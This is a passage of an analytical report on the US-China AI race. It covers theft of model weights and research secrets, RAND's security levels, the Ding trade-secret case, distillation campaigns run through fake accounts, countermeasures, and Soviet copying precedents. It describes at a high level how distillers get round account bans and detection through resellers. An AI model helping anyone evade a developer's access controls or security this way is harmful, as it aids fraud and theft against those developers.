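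Rhodium Group's figures allow a partial test of the self-reliance argument. If the critics are entirely right, strict enforcement makes Chinese chipmaking expand well and a transactional policy keeps it weak. The United States would then have five times China's compute in 2030 under either policy, but its advantage in 2027 would be 12-fold under strict enforcement and 7-fold under the transactional policy. On these numbers, strict enforcement preserves at least as large a lead through 2030 even on its critics' assumptions. It could still be worse if it produced a stronger Chinese industry than Rhodium Group's optimistic case, or if Chinese chipmakers kept gaining after 2030. The ratios also leave out Nvidia's lost sales and the damage from retaliation.

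## Theft of model weights and research secrets

Export controls limit how many chips Chinese developers can train on. A developer that stole a finished American model could skip training and would need chips only to run and improve it. No government or company has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a frontier model, but many specialists expect it. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a background paper to *AI 2027*, cites anonymous polls at AI security workshops that found a strong consensus that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. Attendees are probably more worried than most.

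### Weights and know-how

Model weights are valuable because they contain the result of everything the developer spent on training. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cites an estimate that training GPT-4 cost $78 million. It estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), so a thief could generate a trillion tokens for under $5 million. Apart from chips, the thief would need only the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations), which the structure of the weights may reveal.

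Algorithmic secrets are a developer's unpublished methods, such as better model designs, ways of cleaning training data and techniques for running a finished model cheaply. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also published by RAND, notes that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. That is nearly a threefold gain in efficiency each year.

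A rival that steals a training method must still train its own models, but the method can improve every model it trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, a technique that did much to make chatbots useful. A rival that had learned this technique before publication would have benefited from it with each new model. It would also have needed chips, data and good engineers, and some methods give an advantage for only a few weeks before others find them.

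The earlier formula for compute gives a rough estimate of how much such secrets would help. If a follower had a sixth of the leader's compute and methods six months out of date, a complete and continuous leak would shorten its lag by two to three months. The rest of the lag would come from its shortage of chips.

Research secrets are much harder to protect than model weights, partly because they are so small. Dean compares a two-terabyte weights file with a kilobyte of important research notes. By those figures the weights file is two billion times larger, though Dean puts the difference at about a million times. A developer can keep the weights on a few guarded servers and limit how much data leaves the building. Copying the file would then take months and somebody would probably notice, but no such limit can keep a kilobyte of notes from getting out.

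Methods also have to be accessible to the staff who use them, so they are in code, documents, messages and people's memories. Dean estimates that about 1,000 employees of the leading American company had fairly broad access to its methods and could probably reproduce important ones from memory. Some of them will go to work for competitors.

Even the most valuable ideas can be simple enough to leak in a casual conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The experts they consulted worried most about people, including loyal employees who talk too freely.

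### RAND's five security levels

RAND grades a developer's security by the strongest attacker it could probably stop. Each level assumes more people, time and money on the attacking side:

| Level | Attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | $10,000 |
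| 3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and disloyal staff | Ten people, several months | $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading intelligence services | 100 people, one year | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

The staffing and budget figures are upper limits for a single operation. The most capable states can each carry out more than 100 level 4 operations a year, but only a handful of level 5 ones. RAND defines level 5 security cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most level 5 operations, whereas the lower security levels require that a system can likely stop most operations at their level.

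Leading developers do not publish their security level. Dean judged in 2025 that, as of December 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 2 for weights and Google might be at level 3. Dean also thought an attacker with a few thousand dollars might obtain important research secrets, which would put protection of those secrets below level 2. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that most frontier developers "might already" be following the practices that the lower levels require.

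*Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, says that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops. RAND's standard for security level 2 forbids this. A reasonable guess for late 2026 is that developers protect weights at level 2 or 3 and research secrets at a lower level. There is no public evidence that any company has reached level 4.

Higher security levels burden a company more by making work slower and less convenient than by requiring spending on equipment. Levels 1 and 2 are mostly good habits, such as encrypting disks, training staff and sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At level 3, a company labels its documents by sensitivity, bans personal devices and removable drives from research, and monitors staff for unusual behaviour. It also divides research into compartments and lists who may access each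 one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect employees to start noticing the friction at this level.

Level 4 affects employees' personal lives as well as their work. Staff would face strict rules on foreign travel, have to report certain relationships, and be allowed to work remotely only from approved places. Two people would have to be present for any access to the most sensitive material. Researchers could not use AI coding assistants that run outside the company's own systems, and the company would need shielded rooms and hardware from vetted suppliers.

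At level 5, researchers with access to the most sensitive methods would need a security clearance or something like it. They could not work on those methods from home and might have to live on site. Nobody could work in more than one of the most secret compartments, which would seriously hamper AI researchers because they often combine ideas from different areas. A suitable building can take years to plan, approve and construct, and a company would probably need government help.

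Some of the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted, particularly those from ordinary cybersecurity, doubted that shielding and soundproofing were worth the money. Restricting staff access may be a greater obstacle. Dean forecasts that the number of people with access to a leading company's latest secrets will fall from about 2,000 to 200 during 2027 and then to 100. That is feasible in *AI 2027* because AI does most of the research by then. A company that still depended on human researchers would shut nine-tenths of them out of its latest work.

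### What is publicly known

The best-documented recent case concerns plans for AI data centres rather than a model. Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, began copying confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

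While still at Google, Ding received an offer to become chief technology officer of a Chinese company, Rongshu, and then founded another, Zhisuan. Prosecutors cited documents about plans to copy and upgrade Google's computing platform for China. Ding moved the files to a personal computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning.

In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions, ruling that prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge let the trade-secret convictions stand but described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer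 Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison and ordered nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that in October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and on four entities belonging to MiraclePlus, an investor in Chinese start-ups.

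China may have gained nothing from this theft. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyer told the jury Ding never used the files, passed them on or tried to sell them. The judge's description of the theft makes this believable, even though a defence lawyer would be expected to say it. The case is better evidence about security than about what China gained, because an engineer copied secret files for about a year at the company that Dean considered the best protected, and still worked there more than six months later.

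Other known leaks have no established link to a state. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of the company's technology from staff discussions. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual. In 2026 Anthropic misconfigured its web publishing software and exposed internal documents about its Mythos model before announcing it.

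Weights have leaked too. RAND counts one certain leak, and perhaps a second, of a model that was among the best of its day, citing reports about Meta in March 2023 and the French developer Mistral in January 2024. Both companies had already shared the models with selected outsiders, so these leaks are weak evidence of whether a spy agency could break into a guarded data centre.

Official warnings in 2026 have mostly concerned training on the outputs of American models, which requires no access to their weights. In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of doing this. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) called it "almost certain" that China would continue its economic espionage and recruitment of foreign talent. Recorded Future sells security services, but few specialists would dispute that forecast.

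The lack of a confirmed theft of frontier weights is only weak evidence that none has happened. A spy agency would not announce its success, the victim might not know about the theft, and a government that found out might keep quiet to protect its sources. A stolen model running on a closed network in China would also be hard to detect from outside.

### The arithmetic of a theft

Suppose a follower steals the leader's best model, needs two months to get it running, and then improves it at 70% of the leader's speed. A year after the theft, the leader has made 12 months of progress and the follower has made 7 (10 months at 70% speed), so the follower is five months behind.

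More generally, let T be the number of months since the theft, d the months lost in getting the model to run, and s the follower's speed as a fraction of the leader's. Once the model is running, the gap in months of the leader's progress is:

gap = T − s(T − d)

| Follower's speed | Months lost at the start | Gap after 6 months | Gap after 12 months | Gap after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
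| 70% | 2 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 8.6 |
| 70% | 4 | 4.6 | 6.4 | 10.0 |
| 50% | 2 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 13.0 |

The follower's speed matters more as time passes. With a two-month start-up delay, each drop of ten percentage points in speed adds one month to the gap after a year and more than two months after two years. By contrast, at 70% speed, each extra month of start-up delay adds 0.7 months to the gap, however long ago the theft took place. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent improves its stolen model at half OpenBrain's pace, as in the last row.

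These gaps measure how long ago the leader passed the follower's current level. In the original example that was five months ago, but at 70% of the leader's speed, the follower would need about seven months to reach the leader's present level.

The benefit also depends on how far behind the follower would have been without the theft. Chinese developers have recently stayed a fairly steady four to eight months behind, partly because following is easier than leading. If a follower would otherwise have stayed six months behind, the theft in the example puts it only one month closer to the leader after a year. After about 15 months the gap is back to six months, and the follower would do just as well with its old methods. If it would have been only four months behind, the advantage lasts less than nine months.

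Repeated theft prevents the gap from growing back. Suppose the follower steals the leader's newest model every six months and has a separate team to get each one running. The gap falls to two months whenever a new stolen model comes into use, then widens by 0.3 months each month until the next one arrives. It moves between 2 and 3.8 months while the thefts continue. With one theft a year, it moves between 2 and 5.6 months. After a single theft, it would exceed 12 months in three years unless the follower returned to other ways of keeping up. Even constant theft can't put the follower ahead while it needs two months to get each model running.

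Stealing research secrets as well as weights would help the follower keep up between thefts. If a steady supply of new methods raised its speed from 70% to 85%, the gap a year after a theft would be 3.5 months instead of five. A follower with enough chips to use the methods may gain more from them than from a second copy of the weights.

By the same rough arithmetic, if stricter security rules slowed the leader's research by 10%, it would lose 1.2 months of progress a year, which would be worthwhile to prevent a theft that would cut its lead from six months to two. If the rules slowed research by half, the leader would lose six months every year, more than the four months it would lose to the theft. A company also has to consider its American competitors, which would start gaining on it immediately if they did not adopt the same rules.

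### Why a thief still needs chips

Large models need many chips just to run. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding a two-terabyte model takes 25 of them, and running it takes more because the calculations also need memory. Each group of chips can handle only a limited number of requests at a time, so to serve more people or work on more problems at once, the owner has to load another copy onto another group.

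Suppose China used a tenth of the roughly 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside the country to run such a model. At 25 chips a copy, it could run 7,200 copies. The United States, with six times the compute, could run 43,200 using the same share. China could narrow the difference by using a larger share, but then it would have fewer chips left to train the next model.

How much the shortage matters depends on how the stolen model is used. An intelligence service studying captured documents might need only a few hundred copies, so for that purpose the theft would put it almost level with the leader. A government that wanted the model in every school and hospital would run short immediately, as would a laboratory using thousands of copies for AI research.

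In *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, written in early 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that if China can steal the models anyway, the remaining differences are compute, the time needed to adapt a stolen model, and how well each side uses it. He thinks compute matters most, partly because AI itself can speed up adaptation and use. Export controls would therefore have to cover chips that are good at inference, such as the H20, which Nvidia was still selling to China at the time.

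A stolen model would also be awkward to use openly. If a Chinese company published it or sold access to it, American engineers might recognise their own work. A state that wanted to keep the theft secret would have to limit the model to trusted users or alter it heavily before releasing it.

### One theft or several

Dean's 2025 forecast includes one successful theft of model weights. American companies reach security level 3 during 2026, mainly by restricting the fast connections out of their data centres, but China still steals the best American model in early 2027. The American government finds out within a month and helps the company improve its security, which reaches level 4 soon afterwards and level 5 for weights by the end of the year. Security for research secrets reaches level 5 only in 2028. Only three main models appear before the weights are safe, so a second theft would have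 given China most of them.

Greenblatt expects China to steal more than one generation of AI models. In this forecast, security is still weak when AI can speed up research work tenfold, and only somewhat better when AI outperforms the best human experts, so China probably steals both kinds of model. Greenblatt expects the defences to hold only for far more powerful systems. Greenblatt also expects the United States would steal from Chinese developers if those developers took the lead and stopped publishing their models.

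Dean's timetable of about 12 months to get from level 3 to level 5 looks optimistic, even though it assumes that the government treats this as a top priority and AI does much of the work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the buildings, staff vetting and separate supply chains for level 5 can take years. By December 2026 the preparations were at an early stage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group that is still working out a standard, and the Institute for Progress (IFP) has proposed a national sprint to reach level 5. Work that starts after a theft would probably finish too late to prevent another.

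Spies are a further difficulty for the forecast. Dean assumes that up to 1% of employees with access are leaking secrets to the other side, or up to 20 spies among 2,000 such employees. The rate is based loosely on the Manhattan Project. Dean also assumes that the last spy loses access when the number of employees with access falls to 100. But if each person independently has a 1% chance of being a spy, a group of 200 has an 87% chance of including at least one, and a group of 100 has a 63% chance. Having no spies left at 100 would take luck, or checks good enough to make spies much rarer.

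In the forecast, the main defence against a second theft of weights is the size of the file. Limits on outgoing data would make copying it take more than three months, and American intelligence would expect to notice. This defence is weaker if developers learn to make much smaller models with the same ability, as some critics of the forecast expect.

AI also makes RAND's levels harder to interpret, because they measure attackers by how many skilled people and how much money they need. Two OpenAI models have broken into AISI's hardest simulated network without human help, though nobody was defending it. If AI can do the work of a hacking team, an attacker with a level 3 budget may become as dangerous as an intelligence service used to be. Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses in their own systems, and it isn't clear which side gains more.

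On balance, the critics have the better case about whether a second theft could succeed. It is less certain whether China would try, since a failed attempt could expose its spies and persuade Washington to pay for much stronger security. Dean's forecast also assumed that a single Chinese national project would be ready to use the stolen model by early 2027, and there is no sign of one so far.

### What open models do to the value of a theft

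A thief gains less if good models are free. RAND notes that once a developer has published a model's weights, guarding particular copies no longer has any value. Chinese companies publish many of their best models, so a thief who steals an American model gains only its advantage over the best Chinese one. If the best Chinese model is four months behind and a stolen one takes two months to get running, the theft gains two months at first. With a lag of eight months, it gains six.

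Open models also weaken the case for spending heavily on security. Dean expected DeepSeek's success to make security less of a priority for American companies in 2025. Greenblatt agrees that a stronger Chinese industry makes security look less worthwhile and harder to sell politically. But Greenblatt adds that it also makes theft more useful in one respect, because engineers who can build a model close to the frontier will need less time to adapt a stolen one.

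The argument from open models is weaker for models that the leader has not released. A thief who took Mythos Preview while only Anthropic's staff were using it would have gained up to six more weeks. Even when the lag is short, the difference in ability can be large just after the leader has made a jump, as it was in the browser tests of Kimi K3. An intelligence service might think such a difference worth an expensive operation, even if Chinese developers were likely to catch up within months.

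## Training on a rival's outputs

A developer can also learn from a rival's model without breaking into anything, by sending it questions and training on the answers, which developers call distillation. Originally, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, the term meant training a small "student" model to match the probabilities a larger "teacher" gives to every possible next word. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal enough of those probabilities, so today the word usually means training on the teacher's text.

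### How distillation works

Suppose a Chinese developer wants its model to be better at repairing software. It gathers 100,000 faulty programs, each with a test that checks whether a repair works, and sends them to Claude. It runs the tests on Claude's repairs, discards the failures and trains its own model to predict the remaining repairs word by word. This stage, supervised fine-tuning, teaches the model to imitate good repairs. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts many more problems itself, and the training software rewards each attempt that passes its test.

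*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, describes other ways American models can help a developer. The developer can use them to clean training data or to grade the student model's work when no simple test exists. Answers that include the chain of thought, the working a model writes out first, are also more useful because the student model can learn the method as well as the result.

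Chinese researchers have described some of this work openly. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters article published by AsiaOne, is based on a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train a Qwen model. Reuters found that Chinese companies have since adopted the practice widely and written software to automate it.

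A student needs a good base model, because fine-tuning adds little to a model that is too small or knows too little. When DeepSeek released R1, it also released Qwen models that it had trained on R1's answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores. Active parameters are the learned numbers a model uses for each word fragment:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (hard competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
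|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came fairly close to R1 on all three tests. The smallest kept most of R1's performance on the easier mathematics test but scored less than half as well as R1 on the other two, including GPQA, where guessing would score about 25%. Epoch AI says that OpenAI's "mini" models, distilled from its larger ones, are often worse at recalling facts. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* also cites research in which students kept much of a teacher's ability but were less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

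A developer that trains its model on a rival's outputs also needs chips for reinforcement learning, because a model learns best at that stage from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute, as Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Lambert works at the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit that uses distillation in its own open models.

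### Paying customers and false accounts

Much distillation is a normal business practice. Developers use it to make cheap versions of their own models, and OpenAI sells tools that let customers distill its models for their own purposes. But OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid it without permission. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* reported in late November that both companies had tightened these limits.

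Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so a Chinese developer has to disguise itself to get access. It can use a "transfer station", a business that buys or fakes many accounts and resells access through servers in places such as Hong Kong and Singapore. CNAS found sellers on ordinary Chinese shopping sites, including one with more than 50,000 sales of Claude access. Another operator lists the cost of banned accounts as a normal expense. Many customers only want help with coding or translation, and their requests hide the distillation traffic.

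### The accusations and the replies

In February 2026, OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs and had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions through disguised intermediaries. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts to extract Gemini's reasoning, but did not name a culprit. In the most detailed disclosure, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

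In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it knew of, in a letter described in AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had allegedly used 25,000 fake accounts between April and June. The alleged exchanges averaged fewer than 1,200 per account, no more than a busy programmer might send.

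Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives these rough totals:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 to 4 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba | nearly 29 million | 290 to 725 billion |

For comparison, the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, a model from Lambert's institute, had 20 billion tokens, so the MiniMax and Alibaba totals are large enough to matter. Lambert calls DeepSeek's share negligible, but that may go too far, since Epoch AI thinks about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. However, DeepSeek used some of its requests to have Claude grade answers, and those exchanges were probably shorter.

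The American government joined in with a White House memorandum in April, and the State Department cabled diplomats to ask them to raise the matter abroad. On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI added StepFun and Z.ai to the four companies that Anthropic had named. The agencies wrote that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government probably knew of it. They also accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

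Some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent with OpenAI's release dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for a later version of V3, but that would mean the campaign lasted longer than the agencies state. The error is a reason not to rely on the advisory's details about which models DeepSeek used to train each of its own, but it doesn't disprove the accusation.

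When American officials raised distillation in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that the Chinese side was open to acting against intellectual property theft but promised nothing specific. China's embassy in Washington had earlier denied the accusations, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. In the state-run Global Times, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, accusing Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Alibaba did not respond to the newspaper.

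Distillation is a standard technique, but that doesn't address the complaint about false accounts. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation, mainly to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but contain no instruction to distil American models.

American developers learn from Chinese models too. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes well-known American developers building products on Chinese open models. The American start-up Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early fine-tuning of its model Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Using Kimi's text this way was lawful, but doing the same with text from GPT or Claude would have broken their makers' terms.

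### How much of the narrow gap it explains

CNAS argues that distillation undermines three American defences. The first is the security around model weights, which doesn't stop someone who needs only the model's answers. The second is China's shortage of chips, which matters less when the American company's chips produce the training data. At an illustrative $10 per million tokens, 400 billion tokens would cost $4 million, about the price of 115 H100s with their servers. The third is account bans, which don't stop other Chinese developers from learning from a distilled model once its developer has published the weights. They can also read that model's full probabilities and use distillation in its original, more exact form.

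As evidence that distillation works, CNAS points out that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market keep investing in it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. CNAS also cites a Fudan University researcher who urged Chinese companies to give up their "reliance on shortcuts", and notes that China has a less developed industry for selling expert-written training data. This is good evidence that the companies find distillation useful, but weaker evidence that the benefit is large, because distillation costs so little that it would be worth doing even for a modest gain.

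An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The blog post *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by someone at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils, argues that American developers buy similar material from human experts. Chinese developers could do the same at home but find it slower and more expensive. The author thinks the big improvements come later, from reinforcement learning.

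Lambert agrees that the effect is shrinking, because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final ability. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert writes that Claude Fable 5 probably came too late to affect Kimi K3, which contradicts the agencies' advisory. The agencies may have evidence they can't publish, but data that arrived shortly before K3's launch could have influenced only the last stages of training.

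Nobody has directly measured how much Chinese models gain from training on American outputs. CNAS describes an experiment that would measure this by training a Chinese base model twice under the same conditions, once with the American outputs and once without. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and at full scale the experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores are also inconclusive. Chinese models do better on science and programming than on abstract puzzles. Distillation would produce that pattern, but so would a decision to concentrate on skills that customers will pay for.

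Epoch AI has instead estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. For the Qwen students, the saving was several-fold on GPQA and at least a hundredfold on MATH. A gap this wide suggests that a single benchmark is a poor guide. Across several benchmarks, Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of the method, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Epoch AI also compared GPT-5 with its much smaller mini version, and people preferred the full model's answers only 56% of the time. Epoch AI concludes, with little confidence, that distillation can cut a developer's compute several-fold but probably not tenfold.

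The earlier formula converts such a saving into months of lag. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, doubling the follower's effective compute shortens the lag by 3.3 months and tripling it by 5.3 months, whatever the starting ratio. Chinese developers are four to eight months behind, while the formula predicts nearly nine. Distillation could explain the whole difference if it multiplied Chinese effective compute by 1.1 to 2.6.

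Epoch AI's estimate is large enough for that, but it probably overstates China's relative gain. American companies also train new models on the outputs of their own strongest models, including some they haven't released, so only part of the benefit is unique to China. Distillation may well be the largest reason the gap is narrower than the difference in chips would suggest, but the published evidence doesn't establish that.

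### Whether a student can pass its teacher

A student model that copies every answer also copies the mistakes, so pure imitation tends to leave it somewhat below the teacher. Training only on the teacher's correct answers can raise that limit. If a teacher solves a problem 30% of the time, the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%, so the student can be trained on much better work than the teacher usually produces. This requires a reliable way to check answers, which exists for mathematics and much programming but not for fields such as military strategy.

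Reinforcement learning can take the student further because the student learns from its own successes, but distillation helps it get started. A student that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has less than a 1% chance of solving a problem in eight tries, so it has almost nothing to learn from. If distillation first raises its success rate to one in ten, that chance rises to 57%. DeepSeek showed in its R1 research that a model can learn to reason without this head start, though the Zyphra author notes that this was less efficient.

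American companies have already built student models that outperformed the teacher models whose outputs they were trained on. Lambert points out that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus. The strongest model isn't always the best teacher, and training on its answers sometimes makes a student worse.

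It is easier for a Chinese developer to surpass the American model it trains on than to overtake the company that made it. By the time the developer has collected the model's answers, trained on them and done its own reinforcement learning, the American company has usually built something better. To take the lead, the developer would have to improve its model faster than a rival that has more chips for the same work.

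### The legal position

No American law forbids distillation as such. Breaking the terms of service is a breach of contract, which entitles OpenAI or Anthropic to close the account and perhaps sue, but a judgment would be hard to enforce against a company in China. The false accounts create more legal risk. According to CNAS, they may involve wire fraud or violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers. A trade-secret case would be less certain, according to Just Security, because it is unclear whether answers that a company sells to the public can be its secrets.

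The Commerce Department could put more of the accused developers on its Entity List. But as of June, according to CNAS, the department did not treat answers from an online model as controlled goods, so a listing might not stop an American company from providing them to a listed developer. The department listed Z.ai in January 2025, but by mid-2026 the company had still distilled billions of tokens of GPT-5.5's output, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI.

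CNAS and Just Security both recommend sanctions, which could bar Americans from providing AI services to the companies and could also punish the transfer stations. Just Security warns that China might respond by restricting mineral exports. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill that would authorise sanctions and have the State Department publish a list of offenders.

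### What countermeasures cost

Developers look for groups of accounts that send similar questions, share payment details or run at full capacity from their first day. Anthropic bans the accounts it finds, but new ones have replaced them within hours, and one network ran more than 20,000 at once. Developers also can't see all the use of their models. Amazon's cloud, for example, sells access to Claude and promises customers not to show their questions or the answers to Anthropic. American companies could share what they find with each other, but they worry about competition law and the law on stored communications. CNAS wants the government to confirm that they may share account details and other warning signs if they leave out the text of the requests.

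Stricter checks also affect honest customers. Suppose a company has ten million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillers. A detector that catches 90% of the distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 22,500 distillers and almost 100,000 honest customers. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers, so wrongly flagged customers would get worse answers without warning.

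OpenAI hides its models' chains of thought, and Google began hiding Gemini's. This denies distillers some of the most useful training material, although they have found ways to make models output it. Customers also lose a way to see how a model reached its answer, and researchers lose data they used to study reasoning.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in April that distilled models don't match the originals' full performance, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he also doubted their abilities would hold up as detection improves. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that ending access completely would set Chinese laboratories back only temporarily, and that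 independent ones would suffer most because large technology companies have more data of their own.

The surest defence is to withhold the best models from the public, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. A distiller then has to get access through one of those partners or wait. But the company gives up sales, and most of its American customers have to wait too. Lambert doubts that any leading developer will soon stop selling other companies direct access to its models, because too much of the business depends on it.

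## What earlier cases show about catching up by copying

Governments have often tried to close a technological gap by copying a more advanced rival. Four attempts are especially well documented, partly because Soviet and East German archives opened after the Cold War. Copying usually saved some time, but the copier still had to build much for itself.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, passed the design of the American plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence. Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet project, followed the same route as the Americans, according to a New York Review of Books article on David Holloway's history of the project. Kurchatov couldn't tell colleagues about the espionage, so he suggested promising ideas in seminars and the physicists repeated the research themselves, as Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) reports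 in an account of Holloway's work. Repeating the work took time, but it meant that Soviet scientists understood the bomb they built.

The Soviet Union also had to obtain uranium and build reactors to make plutonium. It took uranium from East Germany and Czechoslovakia and from new mines in Central Asia, where prisoners dug the ore. It tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

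Estimates of the time that espionage saved the Soviet bomb program range from six months to two years. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a more recent estimate of six months to two years, and the Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates of about two years for all the spies together. These are informed guesses, but if they are right, the Soviet Union would have been four and a half to six years behind without espionage, which shortened the delay by a ninth to a third.

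In the 1990s, former Soviet intelligence officers claimed credit for the Soviet atomic bomb. The scientists were furious and published the secret record. They agreed that the intelligence had helped them avoid wrong approaches, but they still had to answer many questions themselves.

### The Tu-4 bomber

Several American B-29s made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East in 1944, which gave the Soviet Union complete examples to copy. The next year, Stalin ordered an exact copy and set aside a comparable bomber that Andrei Tupolev was already designing.

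The B-29 was the heaviest bomber yet built, with pressurised cabins and a central system for aiming its guns, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber*. About 900 Soviet factories and institutes worked on the copy and produced 105,000 drawings. American aluminium sheet came in fractions of an inch and Soviet sheet in millimetres, so the thicknesses didn't match. The engines were a Soviet design, according to Ingenium's *An American in Moscow*, and the factories had to overcome severe problems with many other components.

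The Tu-4 first flew in May 1947, about two years after Stalin ordered it. Boeing had taken about as long to get the B-29 from prototype contract to first flight, but it had more experience with heavy bombers, so copying probably saved the Soviets time. The Americans flew a jet bomber, the B-47, later that year, so the Tu-4 was out of date almost from the start. But it could carry an atomic bomb, which was what Stalin most needed from it.

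### East Germany's informants

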